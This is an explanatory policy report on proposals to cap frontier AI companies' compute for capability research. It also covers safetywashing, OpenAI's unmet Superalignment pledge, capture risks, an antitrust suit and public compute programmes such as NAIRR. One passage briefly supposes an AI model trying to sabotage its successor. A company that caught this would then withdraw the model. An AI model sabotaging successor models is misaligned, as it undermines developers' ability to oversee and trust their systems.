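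The answer can also flip depending on how much compute goes to capability research at the start. If that share is above about 64%, Gan finds that the redirected compute should come from capability research even if customers could use all the freed chips. At such a high share, the last few percentage points add little speed, so giving them up causes little delay. Larsen and Dean's imaginary company is almost exactly at this threshold.

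Real companies seem to fall on both sides of the 64% threshold. Gan cites estimates that OpenAI spent about three-quarters of its compute budget on research and development in 2024 and about half in 2025. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That figure includes serving free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share spent on capability research could still be below 64%.

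The best source of compute also depends on how large a sacrifice the regulator will accept. Once customers lose more than about 30% of the value of their services during the takeoff period, taking further compute from capability research requires less sacrifice than taking it from customers, even if customers could use all the freed chips later. Customers would by then have so little compute left that losing more would hurt them badly.

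The apparent conflict between Gan's baseline and Larsen and Dean's plan comes from their different goals. Gan wants as much safety as possible for a given loss to customers. Larsen and Dean want the delay itself, to give governments and safety researchers time to prepare, and they treat serving customers as a profitable use for the chips. Their plan therefore needs customers who can use far more compute than they get now. That seems plausible while demand exceeds supply, though nobody has tested it by raising customers' share of a frontier company's chips from 19% to 51%.

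Gan's work suggests that sorting research correctly would be worth the effort. When Gan varied the assumptions about how safety research works, the regulator most needed to know whether that research also made models more capable. If customers could use all the freed chips, a regulator who had to set fixed shares without knowing this could end up with a risk of catastrophe 5.9 percentage points higher than necessary. Knowing it would have removed that extra risk, while knowing whether safety research was especially unproductive would not have reduced it at all.

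### What algorithmic progress means for a compute cap

If AI improves mainly because of better algorithms, limiting compute may seem ineffective. Kaplan, who is also Anthropic's chief science officer, gave this objection new support in December 2026. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that set performance records, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He credited rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute was no longer a good enough guide to a model's capabilities.

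This is a serious problem for rules that apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute. Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said the regulations did not cover the Hugging Face attack because they relied on a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

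A cap on capability research covers all the chips used to improve models, not just those in one training run. Researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which require compute. McCandlish, too, said that compute remained an important basis for AI research.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research to describe how the two combine:

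software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Labour here includes people and AI systems. METR estimated that AI caused 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research and development. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra research compute that Anthropic would have wanted as its researchers became more productive. Tadepalli thinks this strengthens the case for restricting research compute.

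Under Greenblatt's formula, cutting capability research from 66% of a company's compute to 15% would slow software progress to about 51% of its previous rate, if labour stayed the same. Gan's square-root rule gives about 48%. To offset the cut, the company would need more than three times as much effective labour. It could add labour by hiring more people or by using AI researchers that do more with each chip. It could not easily do so by running more AI researchers, because their compute would also count towards the cap.

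Rapid algorithmic progress limits what a cap can achieve, but a cap would still slow capability research, perhaps to half speed. Each new algorithm would let the company get more from its remaining 15%, so the cap might have to become stricter over time.

Better algorithms also help people whose chips nobody is monitoring. LessWrong forum user backslashN (2026) pointed out in *backslashN's Shortform* that some plans for an international agreement rely on monitoring all computing centres large enough to train dangerous models. If training takes less compute than the planners thought, smaller centres will be able to train such models sooner. Another user replied that Anthropic had said only that "most" of its models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, so the strongest ones may have used more.

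### Other ways to slow AI down

Pachocki of OpenAI has suggested that companies limit what training achieves instead of the compute that goes into it. They would agree on limits for pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and would not go below a limit until people had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea but points out that pretraining loss does not measure the effects of the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to do things such as write code and solve scientific problems. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. Larsen and Dean's cap would cover reinforcement learning, because it would count as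 capability research.

Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, bases his proposed legislation on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that builds its own successors, and pacing the frontier. He rejects a complete pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first. For the speed limit, he suggests making companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait and has also delayed a pretraining run by six weeks.

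*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time these measures would gain. The table lists these estimates beside Larsen and Dean's estimate for a compute cap.

| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research from January 2027 | About a year to the intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
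| Waiting period of 14 days | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks to the same milestones |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |

The six-week delay achieves so little because research continues in the meantime. All these figures come from the AI Futures Project, which prefers compute caps, and Lifland calls the estimates for the longer waiting period highly uncertain. The measures also differ in strictness, and a company could wait longer than 90 days, so the table doesn't show that compute measures work better than waiting periods.

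Amodei also wants the government to be able to block the training or release of models that pose an unacceptable risk. This could work better than a cap in some ways, as the AI Futures Project acknowledged in its earlier proposal. A constant cap provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, but extra time would be more useful later, when the danger is greater and AI can help with safety research. A cap also can't respond to what a particular model does. If a company caught its model trying to sabotage the next one, it would need to take that model out of service, not just do less research. But the group warned that a malicious or incompetent government could do more damage with a risk-based system, because such a system relies on subjective judgments. It also expected companies to press the assessors to call their models safe.

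Some reformers want to set a minimum for safety without limiting anything else. Gan notes that Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. In Larsen and Dean's example, research other than capability research rises from about 6% of all research compute to about 37%. The starting share is close to what Anthropic reported for safety in one week of July 2026. The final share would roughly meet Bengio and co-authors' target, if compute is a fair guide to budgets and most of this research concerns safety. But a company could reach a third by expanding safety research and leaving capability research as it was, and then more powerful models would arrive as quickly as before.

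## How redirected compute could end up serving the companies that own it

A company that obeys a cap on capability research still has all its chips. It sells access to them, chooses most of the other research it runs on them and is the first to decide how to label that research. A cap could therefore slow AI down as intended while the company gained most of the other benefits. Or the company could continue some of its capability research by labeling it as something else. No government has imposed such a cap, so these are mostly risks rather than documented capture. The closest precedent is OpenAI's pledge of compute to its Superalignment team.

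### More compute for customers

In the example that Larsen and Dean use, capability research's share of compute falls by 45 percentage points. Serving customers takes 32 of those points and safeguard classifiers take another seven, which together make up almost 90% of the redirected compute. A company needs more misuse monitoring when it serves more customers, and most of the classifiers' increase meets that need. Their compute rises only from 21% to 22% of the amount used to serve customers, so the gain for safety is small.

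Josh You estimates that Anthropic spends nearly $10 billion a quarter on compute and infrastructure, so the 32% redirected to customers would be about $3.2 billion. The company wouldn't necessarily earn that much from it, since some users pay nothing and extra compute is worth less to people who already have plenty. In Gan's model, the value of the service grows with the square root of customers' compute, so raising their share from 19% to 51% would increase their compute by 168% but the value of the service by only about 64%.

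The AI Futures Project wanted companies to keep earning revenue in this way, which should also weaken their resistance to the rule. A company that can't easily give back its chips would naturally use them to serve customers. Anthropic buys most of its compute under multi-year commitments, according to a company filing that Gan cites, and can move what it calls "a single, fungible pool" between research and customers.

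The revenue could eventually undo part of the cap. Because the cap is a percentage, a company that buys more chips is allowed to do more capability research. At Larsen and Dean's shares, a company would need about 3.4 times as many chips to return its capability research to the old level. That would take ten and a half months if its compute doubled every six months, or less than nine if extra revenue allowed it to double its compute every five.

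The public interest is another reason to favour customers. Westover and Sheffield (2026) argue in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* that outside access "spreads power and information about model capabilities". A company that kept its best models for its own staff would have an advantage over everyone else, and outsiders would know only what the company chose to tell them. Customers such as hospitals, journalists, safety researchers and rival businesses also find uses and faults that the company has missed.

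This is a good argument for giving outsiders access, but a weaker one for giving existing customers 2.7 times as much compute. The company still sets the price, decides which models to offer and can cut a customer off. People learn most of what they can about a model from being able to use it at all. For spreading power and information, the timing of releases probably matters more than the volume of use. The AI Futures Project's proposal to ban companies from using their newest models for AI research would help, because the public would probably get each new model before the company's own researchers could use it.

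Serving customers can also improve future models if the company trains on records of what those customers do. Larsen and Dean count that part of serving customers as capability work. The AI Futures Project had earlier suggested that companies agree not to train on customer data or buy AI-generated data from outside. Without such a rule, a company could report that it had moved compute to customers while some of that compute still helped build its next model.

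Giving customers a large share would be capture if companies persuaded the people writing the rule to favour customers when more safety research would have served the public better. The large share alone isn't capture. If the public wants a delay, it gets one whether the chips are used for customers or stand idle, and the revenue gives companies a reason to cooperate. The AI Futures Project's earlier proposal would eventually have required 25% for safety research, while all research outside the cap gets only 11% in Larsen and Dean's example. But Larsen and Dean meant their figures as an illustration, and the difference isn't evidence that any company influenced them.

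### Safety research that also improves products

Some of the compute that does go to safety research will also help the company. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind those people prefer. Safety researchers helped develop the method to make AI do what people want, and it also made chatbots good enough to sell. Nobody had to mislead anyone, since a model that understands its instructions is usually both safer and more useful.

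Spillover becomes misleading when a company presents a gain in capability as progress in safety, which critics call "safetywashing". *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared dozens of language models' scores on safety tests with their general ability. More capable models scored better on many of the safety tests, so a company could train a more powerful model and report the result as a safety advance. The paper recommended that safety researchers pursue goals they can measure separately from general capability. The models in that study are long out of date, but a company can still choose tests that reward capability.

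More recent work on pacing has run into the same problem with compute instead of test scores. When the AI Futures Project modelled its plan, it assumed that using 25% of compute for safety research would advance capabilities as much as using another 5% for capability research. The plan gave capability research only 5%, so this spillover would double the effective amount. By Gan's square-root rule, progress would then be 41% faster than the 5% limit suggests. Nobody has measured the spillover, but its size would clearly matter a lot under a tight cap.

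Auditors would also have to decide how to classify the research. Gan notes that cloud providers can see whether a job is training a model or serving one, but telling safety research from capability research is harder. The company knows more about its experiments than any auditor does, and it benefits from whichever label is treated more leniently. Larsen and Dean warn that companies can misclassify research without explicit deception. Researchers who sincerely believe their project is safety work will label it that way, and their managers will have little reason to object.

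Westover and Sheffield propose counting doubtful work as capability research, because wrongly including a harmless project does less damage than missing a harmful one. They want a definition that works even if companies reframe their projects to avoid it, and that experts can apply consistently even when they disagree about how much a project helps. They don't worry much about projects that need little compute, since these hardly affect the total.

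The simplest definition that meets these requirements would count everything an AI company does as capability research. Westover and Sheffield reject it because it would leave no room for safety research or outside access, so they exempt some activities, including "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". The product exemption would let a company openly use some of the compute outside the cap to improve its products. This might not undermine the delay if the work is narrow, but a figure for "other research" could include this product work, so it would not measure safety research alone.

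Suppose a company reports exactly the shares in Larsen and Dean's example, with 19% of its compute for capability research and 11% for other research, but half of the other research really makes models more capable. The true capability share is then 19% + 5.5% = 24.5%. Before the cap it was 64%. By Gan's square-root rule, the pace of research compared with its old pace is:

- as reported: √(19 ÷ 64) ≈ 54%
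- in reality: √(24.5 ÷ 64) ≈ 62%

Gan's other formulas show what the public would lose from this. The table assumes that the company would take 18 months to complete Gan's takeoff period at full speed and that its compute doubles every six months. It also treats all the correctly labelled "other research" as safety research. In Gan's model, half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the other half grows with the square root of the compute it gets.

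| | Labels correct | Half of other research mislabelled |
|---|---|---|
| True share for capability research | 19% | 24.5% |
| Pace of capability research | 54% of old pace | 62% of old pace |
| Delay to the end of the takeoff period | 7.5 months | 5.8 months |
| Increase in the rate of safety learning | 33% | 9% |

The mislabelling removes less than a quarter of the delay but almost three-quarters of the extra safety learning. An auditor who checked only whether AI progress had slowed could easily miss the loss of safety learning.

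This example is pessimistic because it assumes that every mislabelled job advances capabilities as much as ordinary capability research does. If all 11% were real safety research with the spillover that the AI Futures Project assumed, research would run at about 58% of its old pace. Larsen and Dean argue that more auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even at a company under strong pressure to cheat. If they mean 6% of all the company's compute, the 5.5 points in this example would still fall within that margin.

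Strict labelling makes the rule harder to cheat but may send even less compute to safety. Alignment research with some capability spillover would have to compete for compute under the cap with ordinary capability research, which earns the company more. If auditors found the exemptions too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the one for narrow safety work, the one for product development, or both. If both were dropped, nearly all the compute outside the cap would go to customers.

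The AI Futures Project has suggested some ways to address this. A regulator could make companies publish the safety research. It could also have auditors estimate how much a company would gain by using any capability findings in its own models, and adjust the company's safety minimum to match. A company could also meet the minimum by donating compute to outside safety nonprofits. The company would then no longer choose the projects, but the nonprofits would depend on it for their chips.

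### OpenAI's 20% pledge

A company can also promise compute for safety and not deliver it. Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team got well under the promised 20% but gave no figure. Tech Brew summarises a later investigation by *The New Yorker*, which reported that the team got about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

If that means 1% to 2% of OpenAI's 2023 compute, the team could use roughly 1,000 to 2,000 H100-equivalents, based on Epoch AI's estimate of the total. The pledge implied nearly 21,000. An old chip also does less computing per hour than a new one. If the old chips did a third as much as the average chip, 2% of the company's GPU-hours would have provided less than 1% of its computing. Larsen and Dean propose that companies adjust GPU-hours for chip quality, so that a company couldn't meet a target with its worst machines.

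OpenAI later defended itself by saying that the commitment covered safety work across the whole company, which was a wider definition than the original pledge used. It could include testing finished products and monitoring them for misuse, which a company has to do anyway to sell them. That work may well be valuable, but the wider definition made the promise much easier to keep without redirecting any compute.

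Sam Altman's more recent comments suggest that the definition could become even looser. According to Tech Brew, he distanced himself from "traditional AI-safety stuff" when he spoke to *The New Yorker*, and said the company would keep running "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects". A company could meet almost any minimum for safety-adjacent work by relabelling its existing work.

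The newer report strengthens the evidence that OpenAI failed to deliver the compute, but not the evidence of capture. About ten months passed between the pledge and Kahn's article, and the public learned of the shortfall only because people talked to a journalist. Audited figures every two weeks could have revealed it much sooner if OpenAI had first defined the promise precisely.

### How a cap could protect the leading companies

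Companies could also benefit if the rules keep rivals out, and Stigler's theory of regulation suggests that established companies may welcome such rules. Suppose the leading AI company has 1.7 million H100-equivalents, as OpenAI did in 2025 by Epoch AI's estimate, and a newcomer has a tenth as many. If both have to cut capability research from 64% of their compute to 19%, the leader still does ten times as much capability research as the newcomer. The newcomer also loses its best way to catch up, which is to neglect customers for a while and put nearly all its chips into capability research.

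The newcomer might struggle to earn money as well. By moving 32% of its compute to customers, the leader would put another 544,000 H100-equivalents on the market, more than three times the newcomer's total. Customers would probably pay less, but a small company that needed revenue to buy chips would find it harder to grow.

Compliance would add to the newcomer's costs. A company would have to log and sort every job and pay for audits, and some of that work costs about the same whatever the company's size. If those fixed costs came to $20 million a year, they would equal 0.05% of compute spending for a company that spends $40 billion a year on it, and 10% for one that spends $200 million.

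A regulator could avoid most of these effects, and on balance make the market more open, by capping only the largest companies. Larsen and Dean discuss how to limit their plan to frontier companies. In the example, an exempt newcomer could keep 64% of its compute on capability research while the leader dropped to 19%. The leader would then have about three times the newcomer's research compute instead of ten times, and by Gan's square-root rule its research would be 1.7 times as fast instead of 3.2 times.

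However, the exemption would need a threshold. A newcomer that grew past it would come under the cap just as it became a serious competitor, while the leaders would still have the models and algorithms they had developed before the cap. But if the threshold were high, exempt companies might reach dangerous capabilities themselves and shorten the delay. Incumbents would have good reasons to lobby over the threshold, and it would be hard to tell sincere safety arguments from self-interested ones.

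There is little evidence so far that AI companies seek regulation for this purpose. Few of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 raised the possibility, but the interviews took place before there was any detailed proposal to cap capability research. They therefore don't show how incumbents would behave if a government were writing one.

### The antitrust suit over slowing down

Some customers already accuse the leading companies of agreeing to limit competition. On September 18, 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less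 valuable.

The plaintiffs rely mainly on public events. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing down, and Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The plaintiffs trace the coordination back to July, when employees of several companies signed the open letter on pacing (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They argue that rivals may not agree among themselves to "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability", but they don't object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

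The companies had not commented when Fortune published its report, but they have some strong arguments. The plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, and several executives can publicly support a slowdown without agreeing to carry one out. The July letter asked the US government to act, and American law generally protects companies that jointly petition the government, even for rules that would limit competition. Amodei also wrote in his essay that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", which suggests that he didn't think the companies were free to make a deal without one.

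The companies' behaviour also somewhat supports the defence. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that Anthropic saw no need to pause training when OpenAI did in August. That is hard to reconcile with a joint slowdown already under way. After Amodei's essay, Anthropic published its compute figures and wrote that it would expect them to shift "if there were coordination on pacing the frontier", which implies that it didn't think coordination had begun. But Anthropic is a defendant, so its own account is weak evidence.

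Altman's response is more useful to the plaintiffs. He welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation "to begin the work of providing this confidence". He may have meant only that OpenAI would improve its own safeguards.

If the plaintiffs proved there was an agreement, the companies might not be able to defend it by arguing that it made AI safer. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned competitive bidding, supposedly to protect public safety, and the Supreme Court rejected the defence that competition itself was harmful. AI companies could try to distinguish their case by pointing out that a loss of control would hurt people who never bought the product, but the precedent would be unfavourable.

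Whether subscribers would lose anything depends on the kind of slowdown. Under Larsen and Dean's plan, they would get better models later but far more compute in the meantime. If Gan's formulas are applied to those shares, over a takeoff that would last 18 months at full speed, customers would be better off with the cap than without it for roughly the first 16 months and worse off after that. This result depends on Gan's assumptions about how quickly models improve and how much customers value the improvement. A slowdown that left the spare chips idle would give subscribers no extra compute to make up for the delay.

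The legal risk affects how companies could carry out a compute cap. The AI Futures Project thought some of its measures might work through agreements between companies, without a federal law, and it listed representatives of rival companies among the possible auditors. Both ideas would expose the companies to suits like this one, and rivals who inspected each other's records would learn a lot about each other's plans. A cap set by law would avoid most of the problem, but Fortune reports that President Trump has rejected calls for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy".

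The antitrust question is also separate from the question of capture. A private agreement to slow down could break the law but still benefit the public if it prevented a disaster while making chatbots somewhat worse. The largest companies could also capture a legal cap by persuading legislators to set its threshold where it would hold back their rivals.

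## Who shapes public computing programmes for research

The AI Futures Project suggested that companies could meet a minimum for safety research by donating compute to outside nonprofits. American researchers already get some compute from corporate donors through the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The US National Science Foundation (NSF) launched NAIRR as a pilot in January 2024 to share government supercomputers, donated cloud time, models and data with researchers and teachers. NAIRR is public compute, computing capacity that a government provides or arranges for public-interest users, but most of the pilot's value came from private donors. Davies and Vipra (2025), in *Computing Commons*, put federal funding at $30 million and private contributions at $80 million.

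A programme depends on a supplier if it could not easily manage without that supplier, and a supplier can benefit from a programme by gaining sales, customers or knowledge. Dependence or benefit is capture only if the supplier also steers the programme at the public's expense. A university that buys all its chips from Nvidia depends on Nvidia and benefits it, but this is not capture if the chips were the best value and the university chose them freely.

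### Donations of computing time

Nvidia made the largest pledge, worth $30 million over two years. NSF lists $24 million of it as time on DGX Cloud, Nvidia's cloud service. Microsoft pledged $20 million in credits for its Azure cloud. Together, the two companies account for over 60% of the private total that Davies and Vipra report.

These are in-kind contributions (goods or services instead of money), so their dollar value depends on how the donor prices them. Nvidia's price looks reasonable. FedTech (2024) reported that Nvidia offered about 1,000 node-months, a node being a server that typically holds eight AI chips. At Nvidia's valuation of $24 million, that is $24,000 a month for each node, or about $33 an hour. *Chasing the AI Cloud in Europe* (Saari and Wu, 2026) cites average hourly prices for a server with eight Nvidia H100 chips of $98 from the big cloud companies and $34 from cheaper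 specialists. The gift probably cost Nvidia much less than its stated value, though, since the company pays no markup on its own chips.

Researchers given money could have chosen their provider, but they can spend credits only with the company that gives them. The donor can also set the size of each award. Nvidia gave projects at least four nodes for at least a month, so its 1,000 node-months could serve no more than 250 projects. A student who wanted one chip for a year had to get it from another part of the programme. Davies and Vipra's interviewees said that most researchers and start-ups mainly need small clusters of chips.

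Some donors also named the research they would support. Anthropic offered access to its Claude model to ten researchers working on climate change. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for work on AI safety, evaluations and AI's effects on society. According to AIM-AHEAD's *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*, Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in credits in 2025 for drug discovery, new materials and chip design. Microsoft designs chips, so it has a commercial interest in chip design research. But OpenAI's credits could pay for findings that embarrass OpenAI, so a donor's choice of topic isn't always self-serving.

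Donors can also stop giving. *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) reports that Nvidia's DGX Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Google's cloud were all "on pause" in NAIRR by September 2025. It gives no reason, and the donors may have used up what they had pledged. Either way, NAIRR had lost access to its largest private contribution, at least for a time.

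### Who chooses the hardware and the projects

The federally funded machines in NAIRR also run mostly on Nvidia chips. The systems that Michael and Middelkoop list contain nearly 3,500 Nvidia graphics chips of various ages. The largest alternative whose size they give is a San Diego system with 336 Intel Gaudi processors, and there are test systems from Cerebras, SambaNova, Graphcore and Groq. This is good evidence of dependence but not of capture, because computing centres have ordinary reasons to buy chips that most of their users already know how to program.

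NAIRR picks projects by peer review, and a committee then matches the successful ones to particular machines. Every organisation that provides resources has a representative on this committee, which can change the machine a project gets and the amount of compute. Providers' staff know what their systems can run, which is a good reason to include them, but including them also gives donors a say in who uses the resources they donate. Cerebras, which makes AI chips, lists help with "project selection" as part of its contribution.

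Researchers can ask NAIRR to hide their proposals from companies and other non-government partners only if they request solely government-funded resources. A researcher training a small model to study how it fails can meet this condition by using a government machine. But the condition is a serious limitation for safety research, because testing OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour requires access to them. If that access comes through NAIRR, OpenAI's representative may see the proposal before the test begins.

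Microsoft made its 2025 offer through a newer track called Deep Partnerships, in which researchers collaborate closely with a company and each partnership has its own deadlines and review timetable. A company that chose both the subjects and the winners could use the track mainly to find academic partners for its own plans. However, the track's projects face similar expectations to NAIRR's ordinary research projects, which must share their results openly, so Microsoft's rivals should also be able to learn from the work.

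Companies also had some influence on NAIRR's original design. Congress required that a third of the experts on the founding task force come from private organisations, and one of them was Andrew Moore, then a vice president at Google Cloud. Another third came from universities, including Dan Stanzione of the Texas Advanced Computing Center, which now helps run NAIRR, so public institutions can also have an interest in a programme's design. Both men had an opportunity to influence the plan, but their membership is not evidence that either steered it towards his employer.

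The biggest visible change in NAIRR's priorities seems to have come from the government, not from a donor. In May 2024 its focus areas included AI safety, cancer treatment, agriculture and climate, according to Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. By September 2025 none of these was on the list by name, and the closest item to safety was research to "improve AI interpretability, security and trust". NSF now describes NAIRR as consistent with the White House's AI Action Plan. Reviewers consider how well a proposal fits the focus areas, and projects on other subjects have lower priority, so changing the list can shift compute between subjects without any company's involvement.

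### What users pay for afterwards

A NAIRR research project has to use its compute within 12 months. The pilot provides no money for the research itself, according to NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions*, so a team that wants to continue must win another allocation or pay for more compute. Supplier lock-in can begin at this point, with the team staying with a supplier because leaving would cost too much, even if a rival's product is better or cheaper.

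Michael and Middelkoop give an example of an excellent application, from a data service with about a million users a month. The service asked for $16,000 in credits to answer users' questions with OpenAI's GPT-4o for a year. After that, it would have to find a similar sum, get more free credits, or rebuild the feature around another model.

Changing chips can be harder than changing models. Programs for Nvidia's chips rely on Nvidia's CUDA software, and researchers may have to rewrite parts of their code for other hardware. At the specialist price of $34 an hour for eight chips, a project that needs 50,000 GPU-hours would cost $212,500. If adapting the code to a rival's chips takes $40,000 of programmers' time, switching saves money only if the rival charges at least 19% less. A free year on Nvidia's chips can help create this barrier, because the team spends that year writing code for those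 chips.

A public programme can also reduce lock-in by giving researchers access to several kinds of chip. Michael and Middelkoop recommend as a model another application that split its work between Nvidia chips at Purdue University and Intel's processors in San Diego. A team that did this would finish with code that runs on both.

Nvidia wrote in *US National Science Foundation Launches National AI Research Resource Pilot* that it would "harness insights from researchers using its platform" to improve its technology. This benefits Nvidia with no obvious downside for the public, since researchers also gain if the technology improves.

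### How much compute researchers received

Researchers had requested nearly 100 million GPU-hours by NAIRR's first annual meeting, according to OpenMined's *One Year In*. OpenMined is a NAIRR partner, and people tend to ask for more when something is free, but the demand was clearly large. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, estimated that NAIRR had given AI projects access to about 3.3 million GPU-hours or node-hours. The two figures don't give a reliable success rate for requests, because they may cover different periods and one node-hour can include several GPU-hours.

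NAIRR's total capacity is a poor guide to what its projects received. CSET put the capacity at roughly 5,000 H100 chips. Nagar and Eaves (2025), in *Building Public Compute for the Age of AI*, give the same figure and a speed of 3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations per second. But NAIRR projects had the machines for only part of the time. CSET estimated their total allocation at 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which the machines could complete in about ten days at that speed. (CSET left out 750,000 hours that had not been assigned to a specific system, but including them would add only a few days.)

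An allocation gives a project permission to use a machine, but some projects will have used less than their share. When NSF announced in September 2026 that NAIRR had supported over 800 research projects, it did not say how many computing hours they had used.

The best argument for accepting donations is that compute is scarce. Private contributions made up nearly three-quarters of the pilot's combined $110 million, and without them many researchers would have had no compute or waited longer for a government machine. A researcher who gets Azure credits instead of nothing is better off, even if Microsoft gains a future customer. If donors have skewed NAIRR's projects at all, this is probably weak capture, in which the public still gains from having the programme.

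That argument doesn't show that the government should keep relying on donors. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026, but NSF is making NAIRR permanent (Government Executive, 2026). Bruch (2026) reports in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem* that NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run it. The award, worth $7 million a year, pays for coordination, a web portal, training and user support. The pilot's private contributions would come to $40 million a year if spread over two years. The new centre therefore can't replace the donors, and NSF plans to keep working with them.

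Redirected compute could make donors much more powerful. One percent of OpenAI's 2025 compute, as estimated by Epoch AI, would be about 17,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times NAIRR's total capacity. NAIRR's managers would find it hard to refuse a company that offered that much, even if the company wanted to choose the research topics.

### Ownership and access in other programmes

Governments provide public compute in different ways. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mapping global approaches to public compute* (2024) compares programmes in several countries. China has state-run computing centres, and some of its cities offer vouchers that cut the cost of private compute by 40% to 50%. India set aside $600 million to subsidise chip purchases and forbids users to resell the compute. The EU mostly buys its own supercomputers.

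In the institute's later report, Davies and Vipra found drawbacks to each approach. Vouchers are quick and flexible but may simply subsidise incumbents. Governments that build AI-only computing centres risk strengthening the companies that dominate the chip market. Some interviewees also warned that governments buying hardware explicitly for AI have fewer sellers to choose from and so less bargaining power.

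The institute calls the main danger "value capture", meaning that public investment mostly benefits private interests. This can happen without anyone influencing an official, for instance if a government buys at a bad time and pays too much. Value capture is therefore broader than capture itself, though Davies and Vipra also recommend protecting public compute from industry lobbying.

Public bodies own more of the infrastructure in the EU than in NAIRR. The EU's AI factories are supercomputing centres that also offer training and support. They belong to EuroHPC, a programme that the EU and its member states fund equally. EuroHPC owns at least some of the machines, including the one at Sweden's Mimer AI Factory. According to Nagar and Eaves, EuroHPC computers are free for academic and public-sector researchers, and for companies that commit to publishing their results. Nagar and Eaves don't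 mention any share of computing time for the suppliers. The Next Web (2026) reported 19 AI factories and roughly €10 billion in public funding for EuroHPC for 2021 to 2027.

Britain's AI Research Resource is also publicly funded, and universities host its machines. It mainly serves academics, who get computing time based on scientific merit, but also some industry partners. Its first two systems were Isambard-AI in Bristol, which uses Nvidia chips, and the much smaller Dawn in Cambridge, which uses Intel chips. Dawn gives the programme some experience with an alternative to Nvidia, but most of the programme's initial capacity still came from Nvidia chips.

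The US Department of Energy has tried a different arrangement, sharing computing power with its suppliers. In October 2025, it announced two supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory with the chipmaker AMD. A department official said the companies would provide the machines and the capital, the department would house the machines, and both sides would share the computing power. The following month, President Trump launched the department's Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up science with AI.

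Sharing a machine on a government site with its supplier can give public researchers access sooner and for less public money, but the supplier then competes with them for time on it. The public's share could be worth much less than it seems if the company gets priority whenever the machine is busy, or gets the first year, while the chips are new. The terms to examine are therefore how many hours each side gets, who goes first and who pays for electricity.

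### Nvidia's position in Europe

Europe wants its own AI infrastructure partly to rely less on American companies. In a study published by the Friedrich Ebert Foundation in Germany in May 2026, Saari and Wu argue that the effort could leave Europe relying on Nvidia instead of American cloud companies.

Saari and Wu describe a scenario in which a European company trains a model free or at low cost on a public supercomputer full of Nvidia chips. The company then needs computers to run the model for customers, a stage to which European policy has paid little attention. Most companies go to Amazon, Google or Microsoft, a problem that Saari and Wu call "handover blindness". Those that choose a smaller cloud provider will probably still use Nvidia chips. Nvidia also runs a marketplace, DGX Cloud Lepton, that connects customers with such providers, so it could come to control the route to customers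 as well as the supply of chips.

Saari and Wu examined 19 of these alternative providers and found that about 78% had strategic partnerships with Nvidia, which gave them preferential access to its chips and, in some cases, investment. Nvidia's interests can still conflict with theirs, because it releases new chips every 12 to 18 months, which reduces the value of the older ones that providers borrowed money to buy.

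Nvidia's share of public projects seems to be even higher. Nvidia (2026) said in June that its technology was behind more than 90% of Europe's "AI factory buildout". This is a sales claim, and the figure includes systems that Nvidia's customers have announced but not yet built. It's also unclear which projects count, since Nvidia's examples include a Bavarian system as well as EuroHPC's machines. Even if the true figure were much lower, Europe would depend heavily on a single supplier.

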